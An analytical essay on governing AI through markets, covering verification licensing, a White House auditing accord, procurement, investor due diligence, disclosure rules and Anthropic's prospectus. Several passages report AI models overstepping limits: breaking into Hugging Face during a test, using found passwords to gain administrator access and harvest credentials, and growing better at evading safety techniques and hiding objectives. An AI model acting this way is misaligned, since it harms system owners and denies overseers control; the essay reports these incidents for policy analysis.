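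Hadfield and Freedman propose independent verification organisations. The government first chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on biological risk or protection for children. Private organisations then apply for licences by showing that they have sound methods and are independent of the developers. Several compete to verify each outcome, and they design and run the tests themselves. The government can revoke a licence if an organisation misleads it, loses its independence or fails to keep up with changes in the technology.

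In Hadfield and Clark's version, the law requires companies to buy these services. Hadfield and Freedman expect near-term demand to come from insurers, large customers and the courts. An Ohio bill would have courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise.

That presumption helps a developer only where liability depends on whether it was careful. It would be no defence under the strict liability that Trout wants for AI catastrophes, so Ohio's incentive would be weakest for the catastrophic risks that most need checking. Brundage and colleagues worry that governments might give developers broad legal protection in return for shallow audits.

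Competition among licensed verifiers creates another difficulty, because developers have a reason to choose the most lenient one. The government can stop this only if it can recognise a lenient verifier, which requires some of the technical knowledge it was assumed to lack. Still, judging a test is probably easier than inventing one, and the government could pay a second verifier to repeat a sample of the work.

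It would also need measurable outcomes. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a generative AI model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. A tester can check that easily, but a developer can train its model to pass without making it much safer in other situations. It would be much harder to set a meaningful pass mark for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

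### The White House Accord

The American government has so far chosen a looser approach. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to receive the reports.

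The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company hires its own auditor. The Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and so has an interest in formal qualifications, but the Accord does leave these terms undefined. A company could keep its promise with either a three-week test or a year-long investigation.

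Auditors will assess the companies' own controls. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A bad finding goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. President Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, asks who outside a company checks its decisions and what they can do if they disagree, and wants the answer to include a power to stop the system that someone has used or tested. The Accord falls well short of this standard because it gives the outside auditor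 no power to stop a system.

The audits could still matter in court, because a board that has read about a dangerous fault will find it hard to plead ignorance if the fault later hurts someone. But that also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the audit narrow. Schwarcz and Wolff found similar behavior after cyberattacks, when lawyers avoided written records.

### How a buyer's conditions spread

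A large customer can demand safeguards without waiting for a new law. Suppliers that want the contract change their products, and often find it cheaper to sell everyone the new version than to maintain two. They pass the conditions on to their own suppliers, and once enough competitors have done the same, smaller customers get the safeguards too. Tomei and colleagues give the example of the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion and whose contracting rules influence suppliers at home and abroad. Walmart and Apple similarly set labour and environmental standards for their suppliers.

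The closest precedent for AI in "AI Governance through Markets" is the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which has three tiers, from basic protection to defences against advanced attackers. The certification covers how contractors protect government information, whatever they make, although the paper describes it as an existing safety standard for AI. Its history is more useful than its content, because it shows that the Pentagon's buying power was enough to get contractors to promise security, but that someone still had to check whether they delivered it. The Pentagon used to let contractors vouch for their own security, and it introduced the certification after finding that many had not met the requirements in their contracts.

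The paper's comparison with medical devices is less convincing. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can sell a new device in the United States after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Tomei and colleagues suggest that AI buyers could similarly speed up access for suppliers that meet a set benchmark. But the FDA's power comes from its authority to keep devices off the market, not from buying them, so the example is better evidence for regulation than for procurement. Equivalence is also a weak test when products change quickly. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR metal hip implant by this route, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. A new frontier model matters mostly because it can do things its predecessor couldn't, so similarity to the old model would be a poor guide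 to its risk.

Apollo, the paper's main case study, predates the purchasing regulation the paper cites. Tomei and colleagues attribute the programme's success to strict purchasing rules and say that NASA's framework rests on the Federal Acquisition Regulation and NASA's supplement to it. That regulation took effect in 1984, more than a decade after the last Moon landing. In the 1960s NASA bought under its own earlier rules and a 1947 law on military procurement.

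The broader claim is still partly right despite the mistake. NASA was an exceptionally demanding customer, and its orders for the Apollo guidance computer helped establish the integrated circuit, the ancestor of today's computer chips. Its record on safety is more mixed. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts, just over a year after NASA managers had sharply criticised the spacecraft's main contractor. Investigators found faults in design, workmanship and quality control. NASA and the contractor then made the spacecraft much safer.

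NASA's situation also differed from that of most AI customers. It largely reimbursed its contractors' costs, so they did not have to pay for its standards themselves. It also had a strong reason to demand those standards, because a failure could kill its own astronauts in public view. A bank buying an AI model has much less reason to pay extra for one that is less useful to a terrorist elsewhere.

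Strict conditions can also keep out small suppliers, as Tomei and colleagues concede about defence contracting. They cite research in which a 200 percent increase in compliance costs turns a startup's operating margin from 13 percent to −7 percent. This implies the startup was already spending about 10 percent of its revenue on compliance, which seems high for a software company. Still, compliance costs surely burden small companies more, since a million-dollar audit is a minor expense for Google but could be impossible for a company with ten employees.

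### The Pentagon and Anthropic

All of this assumes that the buyer wants safer AI. In early 2026, the Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, when it and the company got into a dispute over the terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon rejected the restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on government systems.

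Pentagon officials said that they wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and had no interest in illegal surveillance. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A commander would reasonably worry about depending on a system that its supplier might restrict or alter. There is also a democratic argument, close to Hadfield and Freedman's, that a private company should not decide how an elected government uses lawful force. That argument supports having Congress set the limits, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed to do more than switch suppliers. The designation also put pressure on other defence contractors to stop using Claude.

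Procurement rewards suppliers for meeting the buyer's goals, whatever those are. NASA wanted its astronauts to return safely, so it pushed its suppliers towards reliability. The Pentagon wanted to use a model without its supplier's limits and penalised the company for insisting on them. Other developers hoping for military contracts have probably noticed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy AI for defence, but the Pentagon could adopt that rule without accepting any limit on how it uses the audited model.

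Courts disagree about the Pentagon's powers. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling stood.

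## Investor due diligence and standardised disclosure

A frontier developer spends billions on computing power before a new model earns anything, so it depends on investors even more than on customers. Investors' due diligence covers the developer's accounts, contracts, technology and management. Tomei and colleagues argue that this scrutiny rewards safer companies with cheaper capital.

Suppose two developers each want to raise $10 billion, and investors expect a return of 12 percent a year from both. If an investigation convinces investors that one developer is less likely to lose their money in an accident, they might accept 11 percent from it. That developer would pay $100 million a year less for its capital, and could spend the savings on safety without falling behind its rival. Tomei and colleagues expect competitors to notice the advantage and copy it.

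The size of the discount depends on who the investors are. A fund with shares in hundreds of companies cares more about a company's average result than about how much its results might vary, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out across the fund. In the running example, the firm with $500 million in assets would pay $8 million for a measure that halves a 1 percent chance of disaster. Diversified shareholders would value the same measure at $2.5 million, half of their expected loss, although it prevents $10 million of expected harm to outsiders.

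A pension fund that owns a little of everything could not escape a disaster that damaged the whole economy, so it has good reason to want every developer to be careful. But it can't achieve much by selling one developer's shares to an investor who worries less about the risk.

### What BP's investors wanted

Tomei and colleagues use BP as their case study. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused the largest marine oil spill on record, about 4.9 million barrels. Tomei and colleagues put BP's clean-up and legal costs at $65 billion and the fall in its market value at $105 billion, or 55 percent. They say that investors then pressed BP to disclose its liabilities, and that BP improved its safety practices and allocated $5 billion a year to moving from oil and gas to renewable energy.

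The scrutiny came after the spill, so the case is poor evidence that due diligence prevents disasters. Investors had warnings before the spill. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and an outside panel criticised safety at the company's American refineries in a 2007 report.

Greentech Media reported in 2020, ten years after the spill, that BP had set a target of raising its annual low-carbon investment from $500 million in 2019 to $5 billion by 2030. In February 2025, according to Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment*, BP cut planned "transition investment" to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion a year, more than $5 billion below its previous guidance, and raised oil and gas investment to about $10 billion. Shareholders had pushed for the change, and Energy Voice describes the activist fund Elliott Investment Management as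 leading the demands for BP to spend less on low-carbon projects and concentrate on more profitable oil and gas.

Investors did influence BP, but by 2025 they were pushing it away from the result that Tomei and colleagues credit to them. Renewable energy is also a doubtful measure of safety, since building wind farms doesn't make oil wells less likely to explode. The case is better evidence for liability, because BP's shareholders had a strong reason to care about a spill that BP had to pay for and could afford to.

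### What AI companies would disclose

Investors can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Tomei and colleagues therefore propose standardised disclosure in seven areas.

| Risk area | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Where training data came from and how the company collected and labelled it |
| Energy | Efficiency of data centres, sources of energy and the renewable share |
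| Compute allocation | Quarterly spending on each stage of development, on safety work and on running models |
| Intended behaviour | How the company wants its models to behave and how it trains them to do so |
| Interpretability | Methods for explaining a model's decisions, with its architecture and known biases |
| Open-source practices | Code and data released, licences and possible harmful uses |
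| Adversarial testing | Scale, frequency and results of attempts to make models fail |

Tomei and colleagues use "risk" to mean any uncertainty, good or bad, which helps explain why energy and open-source practices are on the list. The list has no separate row for accidents, which an insurer or a worried neighbour would probably put first, although the paper mentions incident reporting elsewhere.

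The most concrete proposal is for companies to disclose their compute allocation. Each quarter, a company would publish what it spent on computing power for pre-training, mid-training, post-training, safety work and inference. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. Mid-training adapts it to particular tasks, post-training shapes its behaviour, and inference means running the finished model. Investors could use these figures to see whether the share for safety shrank as a release approached.

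The categories overlap, however. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion in a quarter, including $400 million on post-training and $20 million on safety. Post-training teaches a model both to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests. The company could relabel a quarter of its post-training spending as safety work and report 12 percent for safety instead of 2 percent, without changing anything it does. Agreed definitions and outside audits would limit such relabelling. But the figure would still measure spending rather than results, so a developer that found a cheaper way to test its models would look less safe.

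Tomei and colleagues cite scores on GPQA, MATH and MMLU, three widely used sets of test questions, to show that the industry can agree on metrics. Those scores measure ability, which developers like to advertise, but developers have less reason to agree on metrics that could reflect badly on them.

Developers also worry about giving away secrets. The paper uses the pharmaceutical industry as its example, where companies tell investors about their trial methods, regulatory milestones and timelines while protecting their formulas. An AI developer could similarly describe how it tests a model without publishing the model's design. This seems workable, but the comparison leaves out that the law compels much of drug companies' openness. They need a regulator's approval to sell a drug, and since 2007 American law has required them to register many trials and report the results, including disappointing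 ones. Patents also protect a drug after its formula becomes public, whereas AI developers rely heavily on secrecy.

Tomei and colleagues would give start-ups lighter duties because a disclosure regime designed for a large company could overwhelm a small one. That is sensible for a start-up that builds a scheduling tool on someone else's model. But a company with few employees and no sales could train a dangerous model, so eligibility for the lighter duties should depend on what a company builds as well as its size.

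### Whether disclosure encourages investment

Tomei and colleagues also offer a formula for how missing information affects investors:

λ(I) = λ₀·e^(s·I)

λ is the aversion to risk in the formula for risk-adjusted value. I is the degree of information asymmetry, which is zero when investors know as much as the company does, and λ₀ is their aversion to risk at that point. The constant e is about 2.718. The sensitivity s describes how investors react to knowing less: if it is positive they become more cautious, and if it is negative they become bolder, perhaps because they don't realise what they are missing.

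With λ₀ = 0.5 and I = 1, λ rises to about 0.82 for a cautious investor with s = 0.5 and falls to about 0.30 for a bold one with s = −0.5. The original example project, with an expected return of $100 million and a standard deviation of $40 million, is then worth about $67 million to the cautious investor and $88 million to the bold one. Full disclosure returns λ to 0.5 and the project's value to $80 million for both, making the project more attractive to the cautious investor and less attractive to the bold one.

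The paper does not estimate s or explain how to measure I, so the formula cannot be used to predict whether disclosure would raise or lower investment in risky AI. The wider argument requires s to be positive for firms that uncertainty deters from adopting AI, as described in Premise 1, and negative for investors influenced by hype, whom disclosure is supposed to restrain. These could both be true, since a hospital buying software and a venture capitalist investing in a boom are in very different positions. Disclosure might then speed up adoption while reducing investment in reckless developers, but this depends on the value of s for each group, which would have to be measured.

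### The $330 billion estimate

Tomei and colleagues estimate how much money investors could use to encourage responsible AI. Hedge funds ($5 trillion), private equity firms ($5 trillion), sovereign wealth funds ($11 trillion) and American pension funds ($12 trillion) together hold $33 trillion in assets, and 1 percent of that would be about $330 billion. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, allocated $46 million to AI safety in 2023.

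"AI Governance through Markets" acknowledges that the two sums are not comparable. The estimate is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the paper does not explain why the share would be 1 percent. The total also counts some money twice, because pension funds invest in hedge funds and private equity.

A bigger problem is that investors, unlike grantmakers, expect a profit. Their money also reaches the company only if they buy new shares, because buying existing shares pays the previous owner. If $330 billion of capital cost safer companies one percentage point less, they would save $3.3 billion a year, and each would decide how much of that to spend on safety. Even a small part of it could exceed Open Philanthropy's contribution, so the argument has some force, although the saving is only a hundredth of the $330 billion.

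Investors paid $81 billion for Anthropic shares in November 2026 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*), about a quarter of the paper's figure. Anthropic presents itself as a company founded largely to avoid AI's dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so money invested in "responsible AI" may mostly fund more AI.

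The obvious precedent is ESG investing, which considers companies' environmental, social and governance records. Tomei and colleagues cite a projection that ESG funds would manage $33.9 trillion by 2026. They also report that inconsistent metrics fostered greenwashing, in which companies appear greener without changing much. They want standardised disclosure to prevent an equivalent "safety washing". They think AI risks may affect profits more directly than ESG concerns do, which would give investors a stronger reason to check for them.

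Standardisation would stop each company from choosing the measure that flatters it most, but the standard measure could still be a poor one. Carbon emissions can be measured in tonnes, whereas AI safety has no comparable unit. Models may also interfere with the measurement. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company warned that its ability to measure whether models pursue the goals it intends "may decline as a result".

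Investors' own ratings focus instead on shareholders' concerns. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), which supplies data to investors, scored the company's governance at 8.0 and expected a score between 5.5 and 8.5 afterwards. The range reflected uncertainty about matters such as the founders' voting control and the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. It is reasonable for shareholders to ask about these, but a company could score well on all of them and still release a dangerous model. AI safety metrics seem more likely than not to repeat ESG's problems.

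### Disclosure required by law

Voluntary disclosure also lets the worst companies stay silent. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) proposes using the rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already enforces on companies listed in the United States. These companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They do so in annual reports and in shorter filings after major events.

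Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to define which AI incidents are material, such as major outages, systemic failures of a model or significant changes to its safeguards. Companies would report these promptly and describe their AI risk management every year. Large private companies would have to disclose more once they had raised enough money from enough people, and the SEC would prosecute those that misled investors about AI.

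Enforcement matters because general warnings are easy to make. Tomei and colleagues cite a 473.5 percent increase in the number of Fortune 500 companies identifying AI as a risk, but Strauss and O'Reilly complain that listed companies disclose only platitudes. Even detailed rules can fail, as they did with Lehman Brothers, whose collapse in 2008 deepened the financial crisis. Tomei and colleagues cite Lehman as a case for transparency, but it was a listed company with audited accounts and still used an accounting device to remove debt from its balance sheet temporarily.

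Strauss and O'Reilly argue that competition, rather than "rogue models", drives the risks that companies should disclose. That division became harder to maintain when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, creating a commercial problem by going beyond what their developer intended. OpenAI might reasonably have judged the incident immaterial to investors, because it caused little damage and involved no failure of a product on sale, but the public would still want to know about it.

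California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, focuses on danger to the public. It requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to publish the results of those assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is close to what Tomei and colleagues would want.

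Schwarcz and Wolff prefer this approach to relying on liability, because incident reports could supply the data that insurers lack. They note that the federal government could have required cyberattack reports twenty years earlier if it had not left the job to the private sector. But SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so it might not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The state also keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries. These would help an insurer estimate how often accidents happen, but not decide which developer to charge more. The law caps penalties at $1 million, a trivial sum for the companies it covers.

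### Anthropic's prospectus

Securities law required Anthropic to disclose its risks when it decided to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, contains about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, as Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

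Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other parties' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also says that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Even an accurate figure for safety spending could therefore mislead investors.

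This disclosure is far more informative than a platitude, but it is hard to compare with what other companies publish. SpaceX, a rival in AI, used 38 pages for its risk factors, while Anthropic used 93 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The difference could mean that Anthropic is more dangerous, is more candid or has more lawyers. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, since investors will find it harder to sue over a danger they knew about. Tomei and colleagues' case for a standard form is most persuasive when disclosures are this hard to compare.

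Anthropic also describes these dangers as threats to its business, because a prospectus is meant to inform investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else. Some of the suggested contents, such as the false fraud accusations that resulted from a Dutch algorithm, have no evident connection with Anthropic. But the basic objection is sound, because an accident that hurts strangers belongs in a prospectus only if it might cost shareholders money through a lawsuit, new regulation or lost customers.

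A company's caution about AI can itself be a risk to shareholders. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its position on AI safety could provoke a political backlash, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its public mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less. A lower valuation would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise capital, which is the opposite of rewarding safer companies with cheaper capital.

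Investors bargained with Anthropic before the share sale, mostly over money. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reports that they wanted a lower valuation and were waiting for October's revenue figure. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at $83 each instead of the expected $70 to $78, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Sceptics whom Krudy quotes thought the shares too expensive and worried about competition and the size of the market. The shares closed 17 percent above the sale price on the first day of trading, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

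None of this proves that investors ignored safety. They may have paid less because of the warnings, or decided that Anthropic was safer than its rivals. But there is little sign that they made their money conditional on safer conduct. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests a good first condition: investors should test whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target.

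Shareholders would have trouble enforcing any such condition now. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of shares, and the company already had $131 billion on hand before the sale. This protects its managers from investor pressure to slow down as well as pressure to cut corners.

According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that this could conflict with its safety practices. Mowshowitz identifies self-improving AI as the core of the business plan in the prospectus, where Anthropic says that without such AI it would lose to its rivals. Investors could read about that plan before investing, and many probably saw it as a reason to invest.
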